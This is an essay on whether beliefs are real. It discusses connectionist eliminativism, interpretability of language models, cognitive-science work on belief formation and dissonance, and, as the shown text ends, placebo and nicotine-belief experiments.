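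Causes matter more to the argument. Alice wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. Ramsey and colleagues think people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which of these reasons made her go. She may have gone only to see her assistant, even though she would otherwise have gone to send the e-mails. In a similar case, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

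Nearly all earlier psychological models of memory allowed for beliefs to be stored separately. In a "semantic network", each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest, and can check whether a particular memory search activated it.

### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built a different kind of network, Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies the value of every input unit by the weight, or strength, of the connection between them. It then adds up the results, adds a number called its bias, and converts the total into a level of activation. The output unit does the same with the values of the four hidden units. The network has 68 connections and five biases.

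They trained it on sixteen sentences, ten true and six false. They coded each sentence as a string of ones and zeros (the table gives examples). An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false".

| Sentence | Input units 1–8 | Input units 9–16 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | 1 |
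| Cats have fins | 11001100 | 00001100 | 0 |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 |

A learning procedure called back propagation adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

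The table helps show why no connection stands for a single sentence. The thirteenth input unit is on for ten of the sixteen sentences, six of them true and four false. Strengthening one of its connections would push the answers to all ten in the same direction, so the other weights would have to compensate. The four connections to the output unit and all five biases affect every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" helped produce a given output, because the network has no separate representation of that sentence.

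Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network this would have added one node. Here the weights differed throughout, and no part of Network B corresponded to the new sentence. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since two networks trained on identical sentences can also end up with different weights if they start from different ones. But that strengthens another conclusion they draw. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others, yet these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist (someone who models the mind with such networks) could describe and use in a law. In folk psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a group we can generalise about. Fodor, himself a defender of folk psychology, suggested this way of putting it.

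These are two arguments. If neither network has a separate state that could be the belief, that supports eliminativism. If both have one, but the two states are too different to fall under one law, that supports only kind dissolution.

### The conclusion and its "if"

The official conclusion is that if a certain kind of model turns out to give the best account of human belief and memory, then beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. These models spread information widely over their weights and biases, their individual hidden units do not stand for anything in particular, and their makers offer them as accounts of thinking itself.

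A network without the last of the three features might describe how neurons carry out a psychological process that does involve discrete beliefs, just as a computer's circuits carry out a program. Such a network would not conflict with folk psychology.

Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the models are right about people. They also saw that someone who is sure that people have beliefs could reverse the argument and conclude that human memory doesn't work the way the models do.

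Present-day language models have removed the doubt, raised by Daniel Dennett and some other critics, that such networks could ever learn thousands of propositions. A better objection is that Henry can learn where the keys are from a single remark, while Network A would need retraining. This is a reason to doubt that human memory is like Network A, but it doesn't show that the conditional is false.

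### Could the beliefs be there after all?

A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where nobody could spot it at a glance. The sentence is still functionally discrete, because someone who understood the system could erase it without changing the others. Neural networks might store propositions in a similarly hidden way. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that it was likely.

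Several critics suggested identifying beliefs with patterns of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. On this view, the belief is the point in four-dimensional space with those coordinates. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they rarely think about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time and loses it when the input changes.

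Network A's disposition to produce the pattern lasts even when the pattern is absent, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when there is no water nearby. But the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that the disposition about the hotel was active in Clouseau's inference while the one about the train was not.

Egan questions whether standing and occurrent beliefs need the same treatment. A pattern of activation could be the occurrent belief, while the weights and the history of learning explain the standing one. Models that store sentence-like symbols can't store one for every standing belief either, because there are too many. This seems a fair answer to the kangaroo example, but it doesn't help much with Clouseau, whose long-standing belief about the hotel is supposed either to have played a part in his reasoning or not.

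Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which beliefs caused an action without finding a separate part of the network for each one. On his test, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replies that the test gives the wrong answer when a person has a spare reason. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so on Clark's test the belief about the train wasn't a cause.

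The test is also hard to apply to Network A because it requires describing what the network would be like without the belief that cats have fur. Leaving "Cats have fur" out of training may not remove the belief, since the network accepted "Cats have legs" without being trained on that sentence.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel argue against the assumption that activating the units and connections that encode one representation also activates everything else encoded in them, and offer a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, the network's representations are distributed, but they can still be added or deleted individually.

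Even Network A shows that storing things in one network doesn't make them all active together. Its fifth and sixth input units are on only for sentences about cats, so their eight connections contribute nothing when the sentence is about dogs. However, those connections carry information about cats in general, not the specific proposition that cats have fur. Ramsey made a related complaint about Forster and Saidel's model, arguing that none of its features is both truly discrete and truly distributed. He was more willing to make concessions about whether connectionists can generalise about everyone who shares a belief.

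Egan doesn't think realists need to find discrete parts. Geneticists can treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a distinct cause even if the complicated chemical structure that makes it up has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. A belief could likewise be a distinct cause in folk psychology even if the structure that makes it up looks arbitrary to a connectionist.

This answers the worry that a belief might be spread over many weights, but it less clearly answers the worry that each weight helps to store many beliefs. The sickle-cell gene is a different stretch of DNA from other genes, whereas the connections that store "Dogs have fur" also store "Fish have fins". Egan is right that Ramsey and colleagues haven't proved that such overlapping states can't be separate causes, but a realist would still want to know what makes one of them a cause on a particular occasion.

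### Did folk psychology promise separate parts?

Dennett and John Heil reject the argument at an earlier point, because they think that folk psychology requires much less than propositional modularity. In *Two Contrasts* (1991), Dennett calls folk psychology a craft. People are extremely good at predicting one another, much as they are good at anticipating how a liquid will behave when they tip a glass, and they can do both without being able to state a theory. What they say about how the craft works is "ideology", which can be false while the craft goes on working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett also found it odd to try to refute folk psychology by refuting Fodor and his inner language. (Dennett's own view is that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour.)

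The examples of Alice and Clouseau suggest that people expect beliefs to be more than a pattern. It seems natural to ask why Alice *really* went to the office, and juries sometimes have to settle such questions. But if a neuroscientist told us that the question had no answer in Alice's case, hardly anyone would conclude that she didn't believe her assistant was there. We would probably say that both reasons counted, or that her motives were mixed. People seem to assume that beliefs are discrete causes, but they don't seem to think that someone has beliefs only if this is true. If so, the networks would show that folk psychology is wrong about how beliefs cause behaviour, but not that there are no beliefs.

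### Networks without representations

The 1990 paper had allowed that Network A represents its sentences collectively, though not one by one. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey went further and argued that such networks contain no representations at all.

Tonneau (2011) explains in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, that Ramsey accepts only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind as genuine. In Ramsey's view, much of what scientists call a representation is closer to a receptor or a link in a causal chain. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms, which switches off the heating. One can say that the strip represents the temperature, but the explanation is complete without this. Similarly, saying that Network A's weights "represent" that dogs have fur may add nothing to saying that the weights make the network give the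 right output.

If Ramsey is right, moving from separate representations to shared ones doesn't save beliefs, at least if believing something means representing it. But the claim depends on what counts as representing, and philosophers now have a standard they can apply to particular networks. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) require that a state carry information about something and that the system use this information. They also require that the state can be wrong, which depends on what training selected it to do.

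Suppose a language model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Researchers can check whether its internal activity represented the subject as plural, and then change only that part of the activity. If the model then produces a singular verb, that is some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. Ramsey might not be persuaded, because the thermostat's strip could perhaps pass a crude version of this test too, but the misrepresentation does explain the model's mistake.

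### Looking inside large networks

In 1990, it was little more than a possibility that networks might have some hidden way of keeping propositions separate. Researchers can now look for one, though they no longer expect to find it in single units. A Google DeepMind researcher writes in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that much recent work tries to extract features from a model's whole space of representations, where a feature can be a pattern across many units.

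Millière and Buckner warn against inferring what a trained network can do from its design and the task that shaped it. Their best example of what inspection can reveal is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to "flip" one square, the network chose a move that was legal on the altered board. So a network with distributed representations can have a state that concerns one square, that researchers can change separately, and that affects what the network does.

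Othello-GPT's board state is fairly close to propositional modularity, and it counts against inferring "not discrete" directly from "distributed". But the state is a pattern of activation that tracks the current game, not a lasting memory, so the old reply about kangaroos still applies. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board using many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent method. Othello-GPT also isn't a model of human memory, so it doesn't show whether the "if" in the original argument is true of people. Attempts to edit single facts in a language model's weights bear more directly on storage.

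Philosophers who study these systems disagree about what to conclude. Martin Davies, who also saw connectionism as a threat to folk psychology in the early 1990s, denied that neural networks could meet his conditions for tacit knowledge, which concern the causes inside a system. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can meet them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes a research programme to describe what goes on inside AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, or generalised versions of them. He assumes that one might learn what a system takes to be true from its mechanisms as well as its behaviour, even if no single unit stands for a proposition.

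Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching inner features or circuits to beliefs is too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behaviour. On that approach, failing to find a separate part for each belief would be weak evidence that a system has no beliefs, whether it is a language model or a person.

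## What is the case for belief as a real kind in psychology?

Realists also need a positive case, because flaws in the arguments against beliefs do not show that people have them. They usually begin with everyday prediction. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor argued that people constantly rely on predictions like the one about the airport, that most of these come true, and that nobody knows another way to make them. This success would be hard to explain if people had no beliefs or desires. In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) appeal to the general rule that one should become more confident that something exists when assuming it does makes predictions more accurate.

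This is a good reason to think that something in people keeps track of what they have seen and heard and combines it with what they want, but a weaker reason to accept any particular account of what that something is. Fodor also meant his account to solve an old puzzle about how the content of a thought could affect what a body does.

### The language of thought

Sydney's belief is about some beer, but the beer is behind a fridge door and has no effect on her muscles. Only something inside her can move her legs, and "being about beer" doesn't sound like a property that could move anything.

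Fodor took his solution from computers. He held that believing something means having a sentence in an inner language, the language of thought, and using it in the way characteristic of belief. Like a written sentence, an inner sentence has both content and a physical structure, with parts in a certain arrangement. Brain processes respond only to the structure, but because the structure mirrors the content, the results also make sense given the content.

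A computer that only matches strings can go from "if it is Tuesday then the shop is shut" and "it is Tuesday" to "the shop is shut". Whenever the first two strings are true, so is the third. Fodor thought that human reasoning works in much the same way, so that a belief's structure gives it the effects that a state with its content should have.

A desire can involve the same inner sentence as a belief, but as a goal to bring about rather than a premise to reason from. As Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) point out in *Against dispositionalism*, this explains why people can believe, hope or doubt the same thing. Inner sentences would also explain why anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually think that the mouse sees the tiger, since the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order.

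There is some experimental evidence for such structure. People sort a pack of cards faster and with fewer mistakes when asked to put the spades and clubs in one pile than when asked to pick out the "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although these are the same cards. Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 didn't speed up their response to a 3. A simple association between the numbers might well have worked in both directions, whereas the inference works only from 3 to 8.

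However, if mental states have their effects only through their structure, it is not obvious why psychologists need content, and Stich's syntactic psychology left it out for this reason. Amir Horowitz goes further in *Unreal Beliefs*. According to Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski (2025), he thinks folk psychology succeeds because it tracks real inner structures that cause behaviour, but that neither these structures nor anything else has content. A realist can reply that folk psychology successfully predicts more than bodily movements. Fodor and his caller met because each had a state about the same airport on the same day. If nothing in either man was about an airport, it is hard to say what their inner structures had in common that brought them together.

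### Psychofunctionalism

The language of thought doesn't by itself determine which inner sentences are beliefs. Lewis would have used the platitudes of everyday psychology to decide. Psychofunctionalists think that belief is whatever state plays the causal role that empirical psychology discovers for it, and that the platitudes are only a starting point. People could identify gold by its colour and weight long before chemists found out what it was and could tell them that some of their "gold" was pyrite. In the same way, psychologists might discover that beliefs behave in ways nobody expected.

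This makes the existence of beliefs an empirical question. In *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, Porot and Mandelbaum say that if some state in cognitive science resembles the everyday idea of belief closely enough, that state is belief. If none does, belief should be dropped, as phlogiston was, at least from science. If psychologists found no laws about a particular attitude, such as hope, Porot and Mandelbaum think it would have no place in cognitive science, just as tables have none in quantum physics. But they don't think it would follow that nobody hopes for anything.

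It is less clear what evidence would show that belief is not a real kind. Witold Hensel objects that this sort of realist can give up any proposed law of belief and still hold that "belief" refers to a real kind, because the laws were only provisional. The objection is fair for any single law, but if one law after another failed and nothing replaced them, it would be hard to say what psychology had discovered about belief.

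For a long time, psychofunctionalism offered hardly anything to test. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that its only law seemed to be that people do what they think will get them what they want. They think this is because Fodor and Ned Block, who developed the view, knew a great deal of cognitive psychology but paid little attention to social psychology. Quilty-Dunn, Mandelbaum and Porot have since drawn on both fields to propose regularities in how people form, revise and store beliefs.

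### Believing before judging

Descartes thought that a person first understands an idea and then decides whether to accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare these views to two ways of tagging library books. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so a book without a tag is known to be unclassified. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone reads and tags it.

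Both systems give the same answers in the end if nobody disturbs the librarians. Gilbert and colleagues therefore interrupted people while they were still evaluating what they had read. In their first experiment, 35 students saw 28 definitions of supposed Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so the students could not use what they already knew. After most definitions, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as quickly as possible. Afterwards, they had to classify each definition as true, false, one they had no information about, or one they had never seen.

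A second experiment used silent video of 16 smiling men. The researchers told 20 students which men were happy and which were pretending, and again interrupted the students on some trials.

| What the label said | Correct answers without interruption | Correct answers with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Definition is true | 55% | 58% |
| Definition is false | 55% | 35% |
| Happiness is real | 60% | 65% |
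| Happiness is fake | 65% | 35% |

The interruption made people worse only at remembering what was false, as Spinoza's view predicts. In the first experiment, the share of false definitions that students remembered as true rose from 21% to 33%. When students misjudged definitions they had never seen, they called them false more often than true (8% against 3%), so they don't seem to have been guessing "true" whenever they were unsure.

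These experiments were small. Each student saw only two interrupted false definitions, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the fall in correct answers was clearer. In the second experiment, the interruption impaired students' judgements just as much when they knew in advance that a smile was fake. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people can't choose to be sceptical from the start. But that conclusion rests on 18 students (after two exclusions), who each saw one interrupted fake smile with an advance warning and one without.

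In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark. If they had merely speed-read a false statement about glarks, they were more likely to judge it true a few moments later.

In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) asked participants to read crime reports containing some statements labelled as false, and to recommend prison sentences. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, participants with this extra task recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Participants without the extra task recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

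Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann observe that most of the evidence for Spinoza's view comes from experiments with invented facts. Gilbert and colleagues had a good reason for using them, but outside the laboratory people can usually tell whether a new claim is likely. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People again mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but implausible statements produced the opposite pattern. The same researchers, with Sabine Topf, developed the challenge in *Plausibility matters* (2022).

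This result is a problem for the Spinozan theory, which implies that true statements need no tag, so people should still believe them after an interruption. Its defenders could reply that people had rejected the implausible statements before the label appeared. A simpler explanation is that when people don't remember the label, they judge by what seems likely.

Porot and Mandelbaum reply to a related objection, that participants merely have a habit of guessing "true". They say the critics mostly rely on studies that didn't distract participants, whereas the theory is about what happens when people lack the attention to reject a claim. But they accept that people who expect to hear falsehoods can reject them quickly, which doesn't fit well with Gilbert's result about advance warnings. The experiments are fairly good evidence that people who can't stop to check a plausible statement tend to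 retain it as true, but they don't show that it's impossible to understand a statement without believing it.

### Dissonance and self-image

Another proposed regularity concerns conflicting beliefs. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs, a quarter-turn at a time. They then paid each participant either $1 or $20 to tell the next one, falsely, that the task was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Theories of learning by reward would predict the opposite.

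According to dissonance theory, people find it unpleasant to discover that their beliefs conflict, and they try to get rid of the feeling in whatever way is easiest. Someone who was paid $20 to lie can tell herself that she had a good reason, since $20 was a lot of money in 1959. Someone who was paid $1 believes both that she is a decent person and that she has just deceived a stranger for almost nothing. She can't take back what she said, but if she comes to think that the task was fun, she no longer has to believe that she lied.

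An experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper counts against a rival explanation, in which she feels no discomfort and simply infers from having praised the task for only a dollar that she must have liked it. They gave male students a pill of powdered milk and told some that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects. The students then wrote essays in favour of banning controversial speakers from campus, which most students opposed. Those who felt free to refuse tended to move towards the view they had defended. But if they expected the pill to make them tense, they changed their minds as rarely as students whom the experimenters had simply instructed to write. Apparently they blamed the pill for their unease, so they had no need to relieve it by changing their opinion.

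Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experiments on free choice. A person ranks twelve albums and then chooses between the sixth and the seventh to take home. When she ranks them again, the album she chose tends to move up and the other down. The effect is even larger in people with amnesia who can't remember their first ranking. These experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because rankings are never perfectly accurate. If she really preferred the seventh album from the start, she will probably choose it and also rank it higher the next time, even if choosing it changed nothing.

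In more recent work, Porot and Mandelbaum distinguish two ways that beliefs change. If someone thinks the Amazon is the longest river and reads that the Nile is longer, she corrects herself. But evidence against a belief that is central to her view of herself, such as that she is clever or good, sets off what they call a "psychological immune system", and she explains the evidence away. She may even become more confident in the belief. In one study, people who believed in a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy tended to become more convinced after seeing evidence on both sides.

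Porot and Mandelbaum think this also helps explain why partisanship peaks just before elections, when voters have the most information. In a study of 86 countries, partisanship was on average six percentage points higher just before elections than at quieter times. But campaigns also try to make people partisan, so the figure only weakly supports the theory.

### Separate fragments

Quine described a person's beliefs as a web, in which a change to any belief can affect all the others. Porot and Mandelbaum think people keep their beliefs in separate fragments instead. The same belief may occur in several fragments, and which fragment guides a person's behaviour depends on the situation. Someone can therefore believe P in one fragment and "if P then Q" in another without concluding Q. David Lewis reported that he once held three inconsistent beliefs: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west,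 that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

One piece of evidence is that people can improve their guesses by asking themselves twice. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's roads are in India, and later asked them again. The average of a person's two answers tended to be closer to the truth than either answer alone, and the improvement was larger after a longer delay. Averaging helps when the errors are partly independent, as they are when different people guess. Porot and Mandelbaum infer that a person consults different fragments of her beliefs on different occasions. But she might instead have a single store of beliefs that leaves her unsure of the figure, and each time pick a different value from the range she considers possible.

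Context has a clearer effect in experiments with rats. In a round cage, a rat learns that a light comes before a shock. In a rectangular cage, the light then comes on repeatedly without a shock, until the rat stops reacting to it. Back in the round cage, the rat may react to the light again, although it has learned nothing new.

Fragments would also explain how people can tolerate contradictions. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, describes an experiment about two programmes for reducing road deaths in Israel, where about 600 people a year were then dying on the roads. Programme A would cut deaths to 570 for $12 million, and programme B to 500 for $55 million. Among participants who saw both prices, 67% preferred B. Others saw everything except B's price, and were asked what price would make the programmes equally good. Of these, 96% named a figure below $55 million, which implies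 that they would prefer A if B cost $55 million.

These were two different groups, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least 63% of people would answer both questions in these incompatible ways (67 + 96 − 100 = 63). Lisa Bortolotti concludes that people hold contradictory beliefs about which programme is better. Alternatively, most of them may have had no view beforehand, and each question may have led them to form one in a different way.

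### What folk psychology didn't predict

Churchland complained that folk psychology had hardly changed in 2,500 years. The proposed regularities answer this complaint better than the practical success of everyday explanation does, because most of them would surprise people who know only folk psychology. Few would expect a small bribe to change someone's opinion more than a large one, or balanced evidence to make a believer more certain.

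Some of the predictions are also useful. If rejecting a claim takes attention, a fact-check should work better after a startling headline than alongside it, since the headline uses up attention. Brashier and colleagues found in 2021 that it did. Porot and Mandelbaum argue that this result is hard to explain if people are always on guard against false information.

In *How the Cognitive Science of Belief Can Transform the Study of Mental Health*, Mandelbaum and Porot apply all three regularities to delusions. A person with Cotard's syndrome thinks he is dead but still eats dinner. They suggest that being alive no longer feels normal to him, which seems to show that he is dead, and that he is too overwhelmed to reject this idea. His knowledge that the dead don't get hungry is in another fragment. If someone points out the conflict, he would rather conclude that the dead are sometimes hungry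 than that he is irrational. This is an interpretation rather than a test, but it shows how one might treat a delusion as a belief despite its strange effects.

The more unexpected the psychofunctionalists' laws are, the better they answer the charge of stagnation, but the less the state they describe resembles what people ordinarily mean by belief. At the moment the resemblance seems close enough. The people in these experiments still reason from what they accept, act on it, and are troubled when they notice that it conflicts with something else. The errors and gaps in folk psychology mostly concern how easily people come to accept things and how reluctantly they give some of them up.

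### Do the regularities need belief?

Brains store a lot of information that nobody would call belief, such as how to balance on a bicycle. A sceptic could therefore accept all the experiments and say that they are about stored information rather than belief.

This is plausible for fragmentation. The rat's behaviour requires only an association between light and shock that is easier to retrieve in one cage than in another. Context affects the retrieval of many kinds of memory, so the finding is weak evidence about belief in particular.

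The Spinozan experiments are harder to dismiss. Porot and Mandelbaum argue that the information people accept while distracted is "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that people can use it as a premise in reasoning about many different subjects. The prison sentences are their best evidence, since participants used false details about a crime to decide on a sentence, which the details were relevant to but didn't specify. However, lurid details could make a crime feel worse without anyone taking them to be true. The evidence would be more convincing if participants combined the details with other facts to reach new conclusions, such as which of two suspects had lied.

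Dissonance provides the strongest case for belief as a real kind. People don't usually get upset when they imagine deceiving a stranger for a dollar, or when they remember a story in which someone else did. The participant in a dissonance experiment feels conflict only because she takes it to be true both that she lied and that she is a decent person. The explanation also depends on content. A belief is central to someone's self-image because of its content, and people can express the same flattering thought in many different ways. A psychologist who mentioned only the structure of inner sentences, or only the amount of information stored, would have trouble predicting which evidence a person will resist. The classic dissonance experiments therefore matter more to realism than the others do, and how well they hold up in larger modern studies matters a good deal.

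### Modest integrationism

Moore defends a cautious form of realism called "modest integrationism", which holds that cognitive scientists should keep the concept of belief for now and refine it as they learn more. They may eventually divide it into several concepts and stop using the general one, but the evidence does not yet justify this and may never do so.

Moore proposes that whether to keep a category depends on whether it is useful to distinguish its members from other things. The answer can vary between fields. Cooks have a use for a category of nuts that includes peanuts and pistachios, while botanists do not. Moore calls it "pragmatic elimination" when one field drops a category that others still use. If a category has no use in any field except fiction, he calls this "ontological elimination" and says that the thing doesn't exist. That last step seems too quick, because there are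 surely objects that weigh exactly 3.7 kilograms and were once in Belgium, even though there is no use in distinguishing them from other objects.

Moore's main example of belief's usefulness is research on infants. In a typical experiment, one person sees where an object is and leaves, and then another person moves it. Children can't usually say where the first person will look for it until they are almost four, but much younger infants seem to expect her to look in the wrong place. Some researchers conclude that infants "attribute" false beliefs to other people. Moore thinks this amounts to saying that infants have beliefs about beliefs. He also thinks a general concept suits the research because nobody yet knows exactly what role these states play. A sceptic could raise the worry about stored information again, and reply that an infant's mind may represent what someone believes without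 the infant believing anything about it.

Moore is more persuasive about how hard it would be to divide beliefs up. One proposal separates beliefs proper, which people can use freely in reasoning, from more isolated states that influence behaviour but aren't open to reflection. Infants' states don't fit either group. Infants can't put them into words, yet at 18 months they can use them to help an adult who is wrong about what is in a box. Ordinary adult beliefs can also be surprisingly isolated. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and researchers gave them scores. The researchers later explained that they had invented the scores in advance, but people who had been told they did well still tended to rate their ability more highly.

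Religious belief raises the same difficulty. Vezo people in Madagascar are more likely to say that a dead person's mind lives on after hearing about a burial in an ancestral tomb than after hearing about a death in hospital. Van Leeuwen takes such shifts as evidence that religious attitudes are a different kind of state from ordinary factual beliefs. But a single kind of belief would also produce these shifts if people held it in separate fragments, and a tomb and a hospital brought different fragments to mind. Porot and Mandelbaum themselves allow that belief may turn out to have several kinds, as memory did. Psychologists still think memory is real, though they now study working memory and long-term memory separately.

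## What do placebo and nocebo experiments show that belief can change?

The dissonance experiments show beliefs changing other beliefs, and placebo experiments seem to show them changing the body too. A placebo is a treatment that contains nothing active against the patient's condition, such as a sugar pill or an injection of salt water. If someone's pain eases because she thinks a sugar pill is a painkiller, her belief would seem to be real, since something that doesn't exist can't relieve pain. This argument depends on first showing that taking the pill made a difference to her pain, which is harder to establish than it may seem.

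### Placebo effects and ordinary recovery

Someone with a sore back who takes a sugar pill on Monday and feels better on Friday may have improved without it. Most bouts of back pain pass without treatment. People also tend to see a doctor or join a trial when their pain is at its worst, so they will probably feel somewhat better later, whatever they took.

For this reason the psychologist Irving Kirsch distinguishes the placebo response from the placebo effect, as Bierman, Weil and Dahmer (2024) explain in *Placebo and the law of identification*. The response is all the change that follows a placebo, and the effect is the part that the placebo caused. To measure the effect, researchers have to subtract the change that would have happened anyway, which they can estimate only with a group of patients who get no treatment. Most drug trials compare only a drug and a placebo, and Bierman and colleagues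 note that most of the "placebo effects" in the literature come from such trials.

*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) combined 37 trials, covering 2,900 patients and eight conditions, that each had an untreated group, a placebo group and an active treatment group. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations on average, patients on placebo by 0.44, and patients on the active treatment by 1.01. The placebo response was the full 0.44, but the placebo effect was only the 0.20 beyond what untreated patients gained. More than half of the improvement in the placebo groups would have happened without the placebo.

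Few trials include an untreated group, partly because many researchers think it wrong to withhold treatment from people who need it. Leaving out this group can change the conclusion. According to *Placebo effects in low back pain*, sham acupuncture and sham manipulation of the spine help when compared with no treatment. An earlier review, which looked only at how much the placebo groups improved, had picked out sham lasers and sham medication instead.

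An untreated group doesn't solve every problem. Its members know they are getting nothing, so they may be disappointed or take other medicines. Patients who received a placebo may say out of politeness that they feel better. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore be in what people report rather than how they feel.

### The balanced placebo design

In an ordinary trial, researchers vary what people receive and tell them all the same thing. To learn what difference the telling makes, they have to vary that too. The balanced placebo design crosses what people are told they receive with what they receive. With cigarettes, it looks like this:

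| | Cigarette with nicotine | Cigarette with almost no nicotine |
|---|---|---|
| **Told "nicotine"** | The drug, and the belief that it is there | The belief without the drug |
| **Told "no nicotine"** | The drug without the belief | Neither |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of what people heard, and comparing the columns gives the effect of the drug. The table can also show an interaction, as when a drug works only in people who think they have taken it. Ordinary recovery is less of a problem than in a clinical trial because it should affect all four groups equally.

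A weakness of this design is that researchers can't ensure that people believe what they are told. A smoker told that her cigarette contains no nicotine may conclude that it does if she feels the familiar buzz.

### Nicotine and reward

*Belief about Nicotine Selectively Modulates Value and Reward Prediction Error Signals* (Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2015) used this design with 24 smokers, who averaged 17 cigarettes a day. Each came to the laboratory on four days, one for each cell of the table, in random order. Each day, they smoked until they wanted no more, then smoked one further cigarette containing either 0.6 mg or 0.06 mg of nicotine. A researcher told them whether it contained nicotine, truthfully on two days and falsely on the other two. They then played an investment game in a brain scanner.

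The game used price histories from real stock markets. Players began with 100 units of money and chose what share to invest, from none to all. The next price then appeared, and they gained or lost accordingly. They made 20 decisions in each of ten markets. Gu and colleagues calculated two quantities after every decision to study how the brain responded to them.

One was the market return, the fractional change in price:

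r = (new price − old price) / old price

If the price goes from 100 to 104, the return is 0.04, whatever the player did. Her gain is her bet times the return, so if she invested half her money, she gains 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% of her total.

The other quantity was the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward she expected. Many neuroscientists think that cells releasing the chemical dopamine signal this difference, and that people learn from it. A pleasant surprise makes them more inclined to do the same thing again. Nobody asked the players what they expected to gain, so the researchers used the size of the bet as a stand-in:

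prediction error = z(gain) − z(bet)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a gain or bet was above or below the player's own average so far, which puts gains and bets on the same scale. If a player's gain was 1.5 standard deviations above her average and her bet was 0.5 above, the prediction error was 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. This measure is rough because people who enjoy risk bet more, whatever they expect.

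Both quantities normally correlate with activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine. When smokers had smoked nicotine but were told they hadn't, the striatum responded less to the market return than when they were told the truth (t(23) = 2.62, which would be unlikely if what they were told had no effect). The return also influenced their next bet less, with the measure of that influence falling from 3.82 to 2.75, or by about 28%.

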